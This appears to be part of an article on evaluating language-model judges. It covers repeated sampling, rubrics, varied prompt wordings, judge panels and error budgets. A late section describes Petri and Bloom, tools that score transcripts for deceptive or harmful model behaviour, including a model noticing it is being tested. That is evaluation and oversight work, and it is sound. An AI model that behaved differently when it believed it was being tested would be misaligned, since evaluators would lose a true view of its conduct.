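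### When the one-sentence criterion helps

The criterion's value varied a lot between categories:

| Category | Gain with one sample | Gain with eight samples |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | +1.5 | +2.4 |
| Focus | +2.2 | +1.0 |
| Math | +12.0 | +4.3 |
| Precise instruction following | −1.9 | +4.1 |
| Safety | +3.3 | +1.1 |

With one sample, math accounted for about 1.3 of the 3.0 points gained overall, although it makes up only a tenth of the items. The sentence raised math accuracy from 61.2% to 73.2%, almost as much as eight samples, which raised it to 74.9%. Math and precise instruction following have fewer than 200 items each, so their margins of error are wide.

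The method depends on knowing each item's category in advance. RewardBench 2 supplies the category, but for ordinary chatbot conversations a person or another model would have to assign one, and some conversations would fit several categories or none. The criteria also closely match how the benchmark defines a good answer. For precise instruction following, for example, the judge is told to check every explicit constraint, and a program used such a constraint to label the answers.

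The same criterion can help one judge and harm another. A workshop version of Lail's paper also tests Claude models. With eight samples, the criterion raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's overall accuracy by only 0.7 points and cut its math accuracy from 89.0% to 75.3%. On its own, the loss in math would have lowered overall accuracy by about 1.4 points, so the other categories must have gained about 2.4 points on average. Sonnet may have begun to mark down correct answers that skipped steps, but the accuracy figures alone cannot show whether it did.

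That version's headline gain of 13.5 points comes from comparing Claude Haiku with GPT-5.4, so it includes the effect of changing the judge as well as the effect of the two remedies. For GPT-5.4 alone, the gain from both remedies is 11.9 points.

A scored example from the benchmark was less useful than the criterion. Lail added an answer and its score to the prompt to show the judge how to use the scale. This raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.1 points with one sample but by no more than 0.2 points with eight, and one variant lowered it by 0.5. In one comparison, an example from a different category worked as well as one from the same category, so the example's content seems to have mattered little. The examples may just have made the scores more consistent or ties less common, which sampling also does.

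With eight samples, combining the criterion with an example of a bad answer gave 82.6%, a percentage point below the criterion alone. The difference is within the margin of error, but the result gives no reason to pay for the longer prompt.

### Why the studies rank the remedies differently

The two studies differ most obviously in how detailed their criteria are. Both start from the same six generic qualities, but Lail adds one sentence that serves hundreds of items, while Yamauchi and colleagues replace the list with a rubric written for a single question. Kim and colleagues provide some evidence that this difference matters. On BiGGen Bench, criteria for a broad domain did worse than generic ones, while criteria for the particular question did best. They suspect that the domain criteria did poorly because they had been designed for different questions in an earlier benchmark. Lail wrote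 each added sentence for the category in which the judge would use it, which may be why those sentences mostly helped.

The studies also measure different things. A correlation across many questions depends on whether the judge uses the same scale as people from one question to the next. Choosing the best of four answers depends only on the order of the answers within each question. Suppose a judge is too generous on one question:

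| | Human score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1, answer A | 2 | 4 |
| Question 1, answer B | 3 | 5 |
| Question 2, answer A | 4 | 4 |
| Question 2, answer B | 5 | 5 |

The judge picks the better answer to each question, so its accuracy is 100%, but its correlation with the human scores is only 0.45. A rubric that corrected the generous scores on question 1 would raise the correlation to 1 and leave the accuracy unchanged.

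In the simple error model, the judge's systematic error *b* is the same for both answers to question 1, so it cancels when the evaluator compares them. Noise remains because each answer gets its own random error. Rubrics that fix the scale can therefore help more in Yamauchi and colleagues' study, and sampling can help more in Lail's.

Ties widen the gap further. A judge that gives two answers a 4 loses some information but can still score well on a correlation. Under Lail's rule, the judge gets no credit if that tie is for first place, and full credit whenever sampling breaks the tie in favor of the good answer.

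The result also depends on where the labels come from. BiGGen Bench's raters could see the rubrics, which gives criteria an advantage there. On RewardBench 2, the category sentence describes the labeling rule only in general terms, without identifying which fact is false or giving the correct result of a calculation.

The number of samples does not explain the disagreement. Yamauchi and colleagues used five, which was enough for Lail's judge to gain 8.4 of its 9.8 points. The choice of baseline, a greedy answer or a random one, probably does not explain it either, because GPT-5.4's single-sample accuracy was between 71% and 73% at every temperature Lail tried.

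Peng and colleagues tested how much repeated sampling with voting helps when the criteria are already clear. They first removed about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to check, such as a demand for the "most up-to-date" information with no date given. Two groups of people then labeled the 2,458 remaining cases and agreed on 90.4% of them. Voting barely helped on research reports. It helped some judges more on the much longer coding records, possibly because those judges missed different pieces of evidence on different runs.

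Peng and colleagues also found that weaker judges were more sensitive to prompt changes. This fits Yamauchi and colleagues' finding that criteria helped Llama more than GPT-4o, though sampling also helped Llama more.

### Rubrics, repeated samples and reasoning

Jayarao and colleagues tested thinking mode, repeated sampling and rubrics with three small Qwen3 judges on the same pairs of answers from the first RewardBench. For the two larger judges, rubrics helped more than combining three judgments but less than thinking. The table shows gains in percentage points over one judgment without thinking, averaged over the benchmark's four categories. The last column gives the 4B model's computation relative to that baseline.

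| Method | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Computation, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three answers combined | +1.8 | +0.5 | +0.9 | 3.0 |
| Rubric | +0.9 | +3.6 | +4.9 | 1.3 |
| Reference answer | −1.3 | +3.3 | +6.2 | 1.4 |
| Seven graded examples | +4.4 | +4.2 | +4.5 | 8.2 |
| Thinking | +10.1 | +10.3 | +10.5 | 1.8 |

For the 1.7B and 4B models, a rubric gave a larger gain than three samples and took less than half the computation. The smallest model gained slightly more from sampling. It may have been too weak to apply the rubric, since even without one it did little better than guessing in most categories.

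The reference answers came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger model than any of the judges. The gain from a reference therefore partly reflects that model's greater ability, and the computation figures appear to omit the computation used to write the references.

Rubrics and thinking helped with different kinds of question. For the 4B model, the accuracies in two of the four categories were:

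| Method | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, no thinking | 84.2% | 77.1% |
| Three answers combined | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| Rubric | 95.3% | 78.5% |
| Thinking | 87.7% | 96.1% |

The safety rubrics define a proper refusal, penalize answers that hedge or amplify harmful content, and tell the judge not to reward refusals of harmless requests. A judge cannot derive this policy just by reasoning longer about the question. On reasoning problems, the criterion is already clear, since the correct answer should win, but the judge has to work out which answer is correct. Combining three judgments did not supply the safety policy or the extra work needed to find the correct answer.

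Jayarao and colleagues wrote separate rubrics for each subset of RewardBench, so their method depends even more than Lail's on knowing what kind of item the judge is evaluating. Their main comparison does not combine rubrics with thinking or repeated sampling, although the safety and reasoning results suggest that a thinking judge with a rubric might do well in both categories.

Thinking also made the 4B judge less prone to a common systematic error. When another model padded the wrong answer to make it longer, the judge kept its verdict in 83.5% of cases with thinking and 73.9% without. Lail kept reasoning off in every condition and expects that turning it on could raise accuracy in all of them. If reasoning corrected the same math errors that the one-sentence criterion addresses, the criterion would help a reasoning judge less than it helped Lail's.

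## Can the criteria themselves be sampled?

An evaluator can combine repeated sampling with richer criteria by giving the judge different wording or criteria on each call, then averaging the scores or taking a vote. This can reduce errors specific to one prompt, which repeating that prompt does not, but it cannot reduce errors the judge makes under every prompt. Averaging over wordings has brought judges' scores closer to people's, although some of the gain may come from the extra calls. Varying the criteria has worked better when they came from people or from human labels than when a model just wrote more of them.

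### What different prompts can average out

The error formula for a panel also works with prompts in place of models. If *g* is the part of the systematic error that stays the same under every prompt and *u*² is the variance of the part specific to each prompt, the expected squared error is

- *g*² + *u*² + *s*²/*k* for one randomly chosen prompt used *k* times
- *g*² + *u*²/*k* + *s*²/*k* for *k* different prompts used once each

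With *g* = 0.3, *u* = 0.4 and *s* = 0.5, the error is:

| | One call | Eight calls | Unlimited calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Same prompt** | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| **Different prompts** | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.09 |

The remaining 0.09 is the shared error *g*². A judge that cannot follow a proof will probably miss a flaw in it no matter how the evaluator words the question.

The formula also assumes that the evaluator doesn't know which prompt is best. If human labels have already shown which reading of "coherent" people use, mixing in other readings will make the scores worse.

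*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) derives an exponential upper bound on the probability that a verdict combining several criteria is wrong. The bound assumes that each criterion tends to favor the better answer and that the criteria do not overlap too much. Criteria written by a language model can violate both assumptions because, according to the paper, they may be misaligned or highly correlated.

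### How much rewording changes verdicts

In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3 Opus reword prompts for several kinds of judge, four times each. In one rewording, for example, whether a response is "understandable" became whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". Five models, including GPT-4o and Kimi K2.5, then scored items from 12 datasets using the original prompts and all four rewordings, at a temperature close to 0.

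The study measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two raters. Five runs of an unchanged prompt had a kappa of 0.89. Kappa averaged 0.40 across different wordings, ranging from 0.26 for the quality of a dialogue to 0.69 for whether an answer follows from its source. Repeating an unchanged prompt at temperature 0.7 gave a kappa of 0.39, so sampling noise lowered agreement about as much as rewording did. The paper's headline figure is lower, at 0.24, perhaps because it also includes disagreement between models.

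People who followed the same reworded instructions had a kappa of 0.80. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the paper normalized the human figures to 0–1 without explaining how. If it rescaled kappa from −1 to 1, the human figure would be 0.60 on the usual scale. Some rewordings probably also changed the task slightly, since people rated the prompts' equivalence at 76 out of 100 on average.

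In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) separated the effect of wording from noise. They gave 25 judges each item under two wordings and repeated each prompt. For each judge, they measured agreement across the two wordings and subtracted agreement across repeats of the same prompt.

| Task | Agreement lost through rewording |
|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
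| Decide whether a statement is true | 5.7 points |
| Choose the answer people prefer | 4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant passage | 3.4 points |

Llama 4 Scout gave the same coherence score on 97.4% of items when the prompt stayed the same, but on only 64.4% when the wording changed. The table leaves out judges whose scores were self-consistent on less than 90% of a task's items. Including them would lower the coherence loss to 15.8 points. After allowing for similarities between models from the same company, only the losses on coherence and truth clearly exceeded two points, which Bellibatlu and colleagues chose as the smallest meaningful effect.

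These modest losses on two-way choices are compatible with the low kappas in *Prompt Lottery*. On its yes/no tasks, the original wording produced the same verdict as the majority of the five wordings 94.7% of the time. Kappa can be low despite such high agreement if one verdict is much more common than the other. Numerical scores were much less stable, with at least three of the five wordings producing the same score in only 58.7% of cases.

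Rewording sometimes changed which model looked best. When judges scored four models' answers to factual questions, a model's rank differed in 43.3% of comparisons between wordings, and GPT-4o ranged from first to third. On one set of everyday dialogues, the ranking never changed. Each ranking used 100 items, so models of similar ability could easily swap places.

### Combining the wordings

Subasic and colleagues compared four ways of combining the five wordings on three human-scored datasets. The consensus rule gives an item a score only if more than half of the wordings agree on that score. A modified version uses the mean when there is no such majority. The table shows the correlation with human scores.

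| Method | Upheld | Topical-Chat | LLM-Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording alone | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Best single wording | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Majority vote | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Mean score | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Consensus rule | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Consensus rule, otherwise mean | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

The mean improved on the original wording by 0.05 to 0.12. Picking the best wording would have gained at most 0.02, and the best wording differed between datasets. The majority vote beat the original wording on only one dataset, which fits the earlier evidence that the mean works better for numerical scores.

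The consensus rule has the highest correlations, but it leaves items unscored when the wordings disagree, and those items are probably harder. The paper treats leaving them unscored as a possible strategy and likens it to discarding disputed items in studies of human raters. It does not report how well the mean does on only the items that reach consensus, which would be the fair comparison.

The modified rule scores every item, using the mean when there is no consensus. Replacing the mean with the consensus score on the other items lowered the correlation on two of the three datasets, Topical-Chat and LLM-Arena, so the original consensus rule's lead there must come from leaving items out. On Upheld, the consensus score may be a real improvement, but the confidence intervals overlap.

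The experiment also cannot show that different wordings work better than repeated samples of one wording. Subasic and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the different wordings with an equal number of calls to a single prompt, and that some of the gain may come from repeated judging.

They also trained a small classifier to predict which items are stable, meaning that the original wording matches the consensus, so that an evaluator could skip the other four wordings for those items. They estimate that this reduces the average number of calls from five to about two. However, that estimate assumes the evaluator could skip the extra calls for 69.4% of all items, when 69.4% is the share of stable items that the classifier recognizes. For numerical scores, only 44% of items are stable. The evaluator would then skip the extra calls for about 39% of items, including some unstable ones,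 and would average about three calls per item.

### DeepSeek-GRM and criteria written by the judge

DeepSeek-GRM, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2025, varies the criteria as well as the wording. It is a generative reward model, meaning a language model trained to assess answers in writing before scoring them. It works in four steps:

1. The model reads the question and the answers, then writes "principles", which are criteria for that question.
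2. It critiques the answers according to those principles.
3. It gives each answer a score.
4. The evaluator repeats the process *k* times and adds up each answer's scores.

A second model can rate the runs so that the evaluator discards the poor ones. For example, suppose someone asks for a short, polite email turning down a job offer, and three runs judge two drafts:

| Run | Principles | Draft A | Draft B |
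|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Politeness, clear refusal | 8 | 7 |
| 2 | Brevity, clear refusal | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | Politeness, interest in future jobs | 8 | 6 |
| **Total** | | **22** | **21** |

Draft A wins by one point. But the request never mentioned future jobs. If the second model discards run 3 for that reason, draft B wins 15 to 14.

Adding scores ranks the answers in the same order as averaging them, so it makes ties rarer in the same way.

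DeepSeek trained the model by reinforcement learning to write suitable principles and accurate critiques. DeepSeek found that more runs improved results on several benchmarks and could help more than scaling up the training, though some tasks remained difficult. These gains can't be attributed to varying the principles alone, because each run also produces a new critique and new scores. Testing the effect of the principles would require comparing these runs with repeated critiques based on one fixed set of principles.

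### Why more model-written criteria may not help

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models without this special training benefit from sampling more criteria. The benchmark has 1,147 pairs of answers, many chosen because the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confident. Experts wrote yes/no criteria for each question without seeing the answers. The table shows how often judges chose the answer that people preferred.

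| Judge | No criteria | Judge's own criteria | Human criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

The judges' own criteria helped, but human criteria helped far more, and sampling more rubrics did not close the gap. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 48.0% with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32, while Gemini 3 Flash's stayed between 56.7% and 57.5%. Increasing the number of human criteria from two to eight raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 75.4% to 85.3% and GPT-4o-mini's from 64.5% to 72.7%.

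The human criteria were random subsets of one carefully checked list, so adding more could supply missing requirements. The model-written criteria often missed the same requirements. Across five methods of generating criteria, 54% to 76% of the generated criteria matched nothing on the human list, and the methods recovered only 26% to 54% of that list.

In one example, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human-written criteria reward an answer that asks for the rate. The model-written criteria check the arithmetic, so they favor an answer that assumes a rate of 3% and calculates a result. If every sampled rubric is written for a numerical answer, sampling more rubrics cannot correct the verdict.

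The benchmark selects difficult pairs, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary ones. The results also do not rule out gains for a model such as DeepSeek-GRM, whose training was meant to improve its criteria.

Later work uses human guidance to train models that write their own criteria. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) gives one copy of a model an expert rubric, with a label on each criterion showing which answer it favors. This copy teaches the judge, which must write its own rubric from the question and answers alone.

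*EnGRICH* (2026) trains reward models with critiques written by people. To check a reward model's critiques, another model lists one to five points that a good critique should address, and a verifier marks how the critique handles them. The model that lists the points is not given the human critiques, so its lists could have the same gaps Zhang and colleagues found.

DeepSeek has continued to use generative reward models. According to Kili Technology, a data-labeling company, it uses one to train DeepSeek-V4 on tasks whose results are hard to verify.

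### Auto-Prompt Ensemble and criteria learned from mistakes

*Auto-Prompt Ensemble for LLM Judge* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used human labels to find criteria that a judge had missed. GPT-4o first judged 500 pairs of answers from the Skywork preference dataset and disagreed with the human label on 92. For each of these errors, GPT-4o proposed a new criterion with a scoring rubric and judged the pair again, with up to ten attempts to match the human label.

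This produced 88 criteria. The researchers dropped those that gave the two answers similar scores, which left 40, and then kept the 16 that corrected the most errors. They report that these 16 cover 84.8% of the original errors. If an error counts as covered when at least one criterion gives the right verdict, the figure is weak evidence of the criteria's quality, because 16 random guesses between the two answers would almost always include a correct one.

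To judge a new pair, GPT-4o gives an initial verdict and then one verdict for each of the 16 criteria. A criterion counts as +1 if it favors the first answer and −1 if it favors the second. The criteria override the initial verdict only if the total is above 4 or below −4, which requires at least 11 of them to favor the same answer. This threshold was chosen using 200 other labeled pairs.

The table shows agreement with human labels on 1,000 new Skywork pairs, overall and for the three datasets they came from.

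| Method | All | HelpSteer2 | OffsetBias | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 83.0% | 71.7% | 81.5% | 92.7% |
| Majority vote, 16 fixed criteria | 84.5% | 75.9% | 81.5% | 94.2% |
| Learned criteria, no override rule | 85.1% | 69.6% | 86.6% | 92.6% |
| Learned criteria with override rule | 86.2% | 72.2% | 91.0% | 90.0% |

The paper's introduction gives 83.6% for a single verdict. The full method beat the majority vote by 1.7 points, or 17 pairs, and each score has a margin of error of about two points. The lead came entirely from OffsetBias, a dataset designed to counter judges' biases. On the other two datasets, the majority vote scored about four points higher.

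The full method uses 17 calls and the majority vote uses 16, not counting the labels and calls needed to find the criteria. Both vary the criteria, but the full method learns them and the majority vote takes them from a fixed list. The experiment therefore tests whether learned criteria are better than fixed ones, and does not compare varied criteria with 16 samples of a single prompt.

The learned criteria also helped on RewardBench without further training. On six of its subsets, excluding math and code, GPT-4o agreed with the labels 90.5% of the time using the criteria, compared with 87.2% for a single verdict and 87.4% for the majority vote. This gain required the override rule. Without it, agreement was 86.8% overall, and on the AlpacaEval subset it fell to 77.2%, from 96.6% with a single verdict. With the rule, agreement on that subset was 92.8%, still below that of a single verdict.

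The same criteria raised agreement from 79.0% to 81.7% for a small Qwen 2.5 judge and from 83.3% to 86.8% for a larger one. The criteria learned from GPT-4o's mistakes therefore covered requirements that other judges missed too. With a "monolithic prompt", apparently one containing all the learned criteria, GPT-4o reached 86.9% agreement, slightly below its result with no added criteria. On LLMBar, however, that prompt raised agreement from 71.6% to 82.6%, compared with 85.2% for the full method.

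## How should an evaluator choose for a given task and budget?

An evaluator can find out whether a task needs repeated sampling or richer criteria by labeling about 100 items by hand, running the judge several times on each, and checking whether its errors change between runs. Repeated sampling helps most with decisions about single items and comparisons of two systems on the same items. For a system's average score, judging new items usually helps more than rejudging the same ones.

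### A pilot with 100 items

Suppose a judge marks answers as pass or fail. The evaluator labels 100 answers without looking at the judge's verdicts, then runs the judge five times on each. The table shows invented results for two tasks.

| Correct verdicts out of five | Task A: answers | Task B: answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 74 | 60 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 |
| 3 | 4 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 12 | 3 |
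| **Accuracy, one run** | **82.0%** | **84.4%** |
| **Accuracy, majority of five** | **83.0%** | **90.0%** |

On task A, a single run makes 18 errors on average, and 12 of them come from answers that the judge got wrong every time, so voting barely helps. On task B, most errors come from the 37 answers with split verdicts, and the majority is right on 30 of them. The evaluator can also estimate what three votes would achieve by averaging over every way of picking three of the five runs. The result is 82.7% for task A and 88.5% for task B, so three votes would give most of the gain on task B.

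The evaluator should then read the 12 answers that the judge always got wrong on task A. If the judge passed answers that leave out something the labeler required, the criterion should state that requirement. If the judge missed factual errors, a reference answer may help. If it could not follow the reasoning, the task probably needs a stronger judge or one that reasons before giving a verdict. Some of the 12 may be labeling mistakes, so a second person should check their labels, along with some on which the judge and the labeler agreed, because rechecking only the disagreements can only raise the judge's measured accuracy.

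The pilot should cover every kind of item in the full evaluation, because the variance between repeated judgments can differ from one kind to another. On the AILuminate safety benchmark, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that this variance ranged from 0.001 for specialized advice to 0.033 for sex crimes.

Developers often use fewer than 100 labels, and Chrome for Developers recommends 30 to 50 in *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)*. By Wilson's method, which suits small samples, a judge that is right on 33 of 40 items has a 95% confidence interval of 68% to 91%, and one that is right on 82 of 100 has an interval of 73% to 88%. Either sample can show which kind of error is most common, but neither can distinguish two prompts that differ by a few points. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT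 in LLM Evals* that the usual error bars, which assume a normal distribution, are inadequate for small test sets. For a judge that is right on all 50 items, the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero, while Wilson's interval runs from 93% to 100%.

An evaluator who rewrites the criteria until the judge gets the pilot items right needs other items to test the final version. Suppose ten prompts are all 80% accurate and make independent errors. On a set of 50 items, the best of the ten will score about 88% on average, just by luck. The simplest safeguard is to improve the prompt on half of the labeled items and keep the other half for one final test.

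*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) measured the same effect in a related task. The researchers simulated several versions of a conversation with a model under test and picked the version that looked most like real use. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the chosen versions beat real conversations in 25.8% of the comparisons used to choose them, but only 17.6% of the comparisons held back for testing. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 4.6% to 1.6%, which was no better than the 2.0% for ordinary simulated conversations.

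### Decisions about single items

When an evaluator picks the best answer, blocks a release or flags a transcript for review, noise on other items can't cancel the judge's error on the item being decided. Suppose the evaluator flags any transcript that scores at least 7 out of 10, and the judge gives one transcript a 6 with probability 0.6 and a 7 with probability 0.4. A single call flags it 40% of the time. The mean of five scores reaches 7 only if all five are 7s, which happens about 1% of the time.

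Repeating the call is wasteful for a transcript that the judge always scores 2, so an evaluator can score every transcript once and rescore only those that land near the threshold. But if the pilot shows that the judge is consistently wrong on some kind of transcript, a person has to review those transcripts until better criteria or another judge fixes the problem.

### When one kind of error costs more

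Accepting a bad output can cost far more than sending a good one to a person for review. In that case, an evaluator may accept an output only if every judge on a panel approves it. Suppose each judge accepts 95% of correct outputs and 40% of incorrect ones, and the judges err independently:

| Rule | Correct outputs accepted | Incorrect outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 95.0% | 40.0% |
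| Majority of three | 99.3% | 35.2% |
| All three | 85.7% | 6.4% |
| All five | 77.4% | 1.0% |

For a batch of 1,000 outputs, 900 of them correct, an evaluator might assign a penalty of 1 to each wrongly rejected output and 20 to each wrongly accepted one. The total penalty is then about 710 under majority voting and 256 when all three judges must agree. If both errors carry a penalty of 1, majority voting has the lower total (42 against 135).

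In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) tested unanimous panels on database queries written in SQL. Six open models each wrote one query for each of 82 requests about an online store, then judged all 492 queries. A query counted as correct if it returned the same results as a human-written one on ten test databases. The researchers tried every possible panel of one to six judges.

Some single judges accepted nearly all correct queries but also more than 60% of incorrect ones. The best panels of two or three also accepted nearly all correct queries, along with a little under 60% of incorrect ones. Panels of four or five accepted few incorrect queries but rejected more correct ones. Panels helped less than in the table above, as expected when judges share errors.

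Five of the six models answered almost every request correctly, so the rates for incorrect queries are probably based on few cases, mostly from the sixth model. The study also did not test majority voting, or a single judge with a stricter threshold, which might achieve a similar trade-off with fewer calls.

When a panel must agree unanimously to accept an output, one overly strict judge can block good outputs, however strong the other judges are. Panels with weaker models tended to do worse in the SQL study. For flagging dangerous transcripts, where a miss is the more serious error, the equivalent rule is to flag a transcript if any judge does, which produces more false alarms.

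### Estimating an average score

If the items are a random sample of the tasks that matter, the variance of a system's average score is

(item variance + noise variance / *k*) / *n*

where *n* is the number of items, *k* is the number of samples per item, and the item variance measures how much the items' scores would differ without noise. The standard error is the square root of this. With a standard deviation of 2 between items and 1 for noise:

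| Items | Samples per item | Judge calls | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 0.100 |
| 500 | 8 | 4,000 | 0.091 |
| 500 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.089 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.071 |

Doubling the number of items helps more than unlimited repeats on the same items. For a fixed number of calls, noise contributes the same amount to the error however the evaluator divides the calls, so it is best to cover as many items as possible.

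*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applied this formula to 16 models that each solved 99 programming problems five times. Automatic tests graded the code, so the noise came from the models' answers, not from a judge. Unlimited repeats would have narrowed the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and 23% for the noisiest. For Yagubyan's pointwise scores, where 55.3% of the variance was between questions, the same calculation gives a narrowing of at most 26%.

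Treating repeats as new items makes a result look too precise. In the example above, counting eight scores for each of 500 items as 4,000 independent scores would give a standard error of 0.035 instead of 0.091. Zhou and colleagues found that this mistake made intervals about half as wide as they should be for drawing conclusions about new problems. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighboring models in their ranking were too close to tell apart.

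Repeats become worthwhile when new items are expensive. Zhou and colleagues derive the best number of repeats, which for a judge becomes

*k* = √(noise variance × cost of an item / (item variance × cost of a judge call))

With the standard deviations above, the best *k* is 2 if a new item costs as much as 16 judge calls and 5 if it costs as much as 100.

The system under test may also answer the same question differently each time. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) collected three responses to each question and graded each response three times. The variance between responses was 1.6 to 3.1 times the variance between gradings, so the budget was better spent on new responses. Grading three responses once each averages out both the system's noise and the judge's, while grading one response three times averages out only the judge's.

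Rates based on a threshold are an exception, because noise can shift them in one direction. Suppose a tenth of transcripts are like the one that scores 6 or 7, and the rest always score far below the threshold of 7. The judge will flag about 4% of transcripts if it uses single scores, however many transcripts the evaluator tests, but only 0.1% if it uses the mean of five scores.

### Comparing two systems

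Repeats help more when an evaluator compares two systems on the same items. A hard question usually lowers both scores, so most of the variance between items cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. The noise does not cancel, because each system's score has its own. The variance of the average difference is

(variance of the true differences + 2 × noise variance / *k*) / *n*

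Suppose the two systems' true scores have a correlation of 0.9 across items and the other figures stay the same. The variance of the true differences is then 2 × 4 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.8, and the standard errors are:

| | One sample | Eight samples |
|---|---|---|
| Different 500 items for each system | 0.141 | 0.128 |
| Same 500 items for both systems | 0.075 | 0.046 |

Eight samples reduce the standard error by 9% with different items and by 39% with the same items. In real comparisons between many pairs of models, *Measuring all the noises of LLM evals* (Sida Wang, 2025) found that the noise from models' varying answers was typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions, which is when averaging repeated samples helps most.

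### Errors that no sample size removes

More items and more samples narrow the error bars but don't remove systematic error. A judge that scores one system 0.3 points too high because of its style will still do so after a million items.

A judge that treats both systems alike can also distort the gap between them. Suppose it passes 95% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. A system whose answers are 80% good then has a pass rate of 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 30% = 82%, and one whose answers are 50% good has a pass rate of 62.5%. The 30-point gap between them shrinks to 19.5 points. An evaluator who has estimated both of the judge's rates in a pilot can work back to the share of good answers, which for the second system is (62.5 − 30) / (95 − 30) = 50%. This works only if the judge's rates are the same for both systems, and the 30% may be estimated from only a few bad answers in the pilot.

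With enough items, differences between judges can become the main source of uncertainty. On MT-Bench, *CyclicJudge* (2026) attributes more than 94% of the variance in a system's benchmark score to fixed differences in how strict the judges are. On AILuminate, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines* attributes 73% of the variance in ratings to the choice of judge and its interactions with items and prompts. Scores from different judges are therefore hard to compare, even when their error bars are narrow.

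### Comparing the costs

An evaluator pays for extra samples on every output, but pays for writing a criterion only once per task, or once per question if each question has its own rubric. If a judge call costs $0.01, taking eight samples instead of one adds $0.04 per output at Lail's cost ratio. If an expert costs $100 an hour, a task criterion that takes five hours to write costs $500, as much as the extra samples for 12,500 outputs. A benchmark with 500 questions produces that many outputs when it evaluates 25 systems.

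The cost of writing a separate rubric for every question is much harder to justify. At the 28 hours per question that Sharma and colleagues report, each rubric would cost $2,800, which would pay for the extra samples for 70,000 answers to that question. Such rubrics make sense for a benchmark that many people will reuse, or when no number of extra samples would correct the judge's errors.

The pilot also mainly requires human time. Labeling 100 pairs of answers would take 12 to 17 hours at the pace of the researchers Feng and colleagues timed, while five runs of the judge would cost $5.

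### How Petri and Bloom use their judges

Petri is an open-source tool for finding harmful or deceptive behavior in language models. Anthropic released it in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. One model plays the user and simulates the tools, and a judge then scores the transcript. The current version, which Meridian Labs describes in *Inspect Petri*, has 38 built-in criteria. The judge scores each one from 1 to 10 and cites particular messages to justify the score.

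The criteria describe some score levels and warn about likely mistakes. For awareness of being tested, a transcript gets a 10 if the model says it is in a test and explains how it knows. Before giving more than a 1, the judge must check that the simulated user had not already told the model it was in a test.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran 181 scenarios with two models as the simulated user, giving 362 transcripts per system. Three judges from different companies scored each transcript once. This design uses the budget for more transcripts and different judges instead of repeated samples. Anthropic says the scores are mainly useful for comparing systems, because their absolute level depends on which scenarios the test includes.

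The *Scorer* page of Petri's documentation tells users who write their own criteria to check a sample of scores by hand and adjust the wording. *Improving Evaluation Realism* did such a check for awareness of being tested, comparing one researcher's ratings of 65 transcripts with those of several judges. Claude Opus 5 had a rank correlation of 0.763 with the human ratings when it scored all the criteria in one call and 0.815 when it scored awareness alone. Its average bias shrank from −1.02 points to −0.15. Averaging the scores of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar correlation (0.799) and the smallest average error, so the researchers used that pair.

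The check has three weaknesses. The rater could see the judges' scores and reasons, though not their names, and this may have biased the human ratings toward the judges'. The sample contained only transcripts that at least one judge had flagged, so it could not reveal cases that every judge missed. The researchers also used the same 65 ratings both to choose the final setup and to validate it.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), a companion tool, measures how often a model shows one chosen behavior and reports the share of transcripts that score at least 7 out of 10. The researchers finished the judge's instructions before labeling 40 transcripts to test it, which avoids tuning on the test labels. As the judge, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation with the human scores, at 0.86. The researchers note that they had refined the instructions by studying the mistakes of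 the two top-ranked judges, both Claude models, which probably favored those judges. The 40 transcripts covered 12 behaviors, with three or four transcripts each, which is too few to validate the judge on any one behavior.

When judges scored the same transcripts five times, with part of the prompt changed on each call to prevent caching, Claude Sonnet 4's scores almost never changed, while GPT-5's varied a lot. Repeated sampling would therefore be nearly useless with Claude Sonnet 4 but could help with GPT-5, especially for transcripts scoring near the threshold of 7.

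### What to report about a judge

Readers need enough detail to repeat the judging and to see how far to trust it. A report should state:

- The exact judge model, the full prompt and criteria, the temperature and whether the judge reasoned first. Meridian Labs, in *Petri Bloom*, asks users to cite Bloom results with their full configuration for the same reason.
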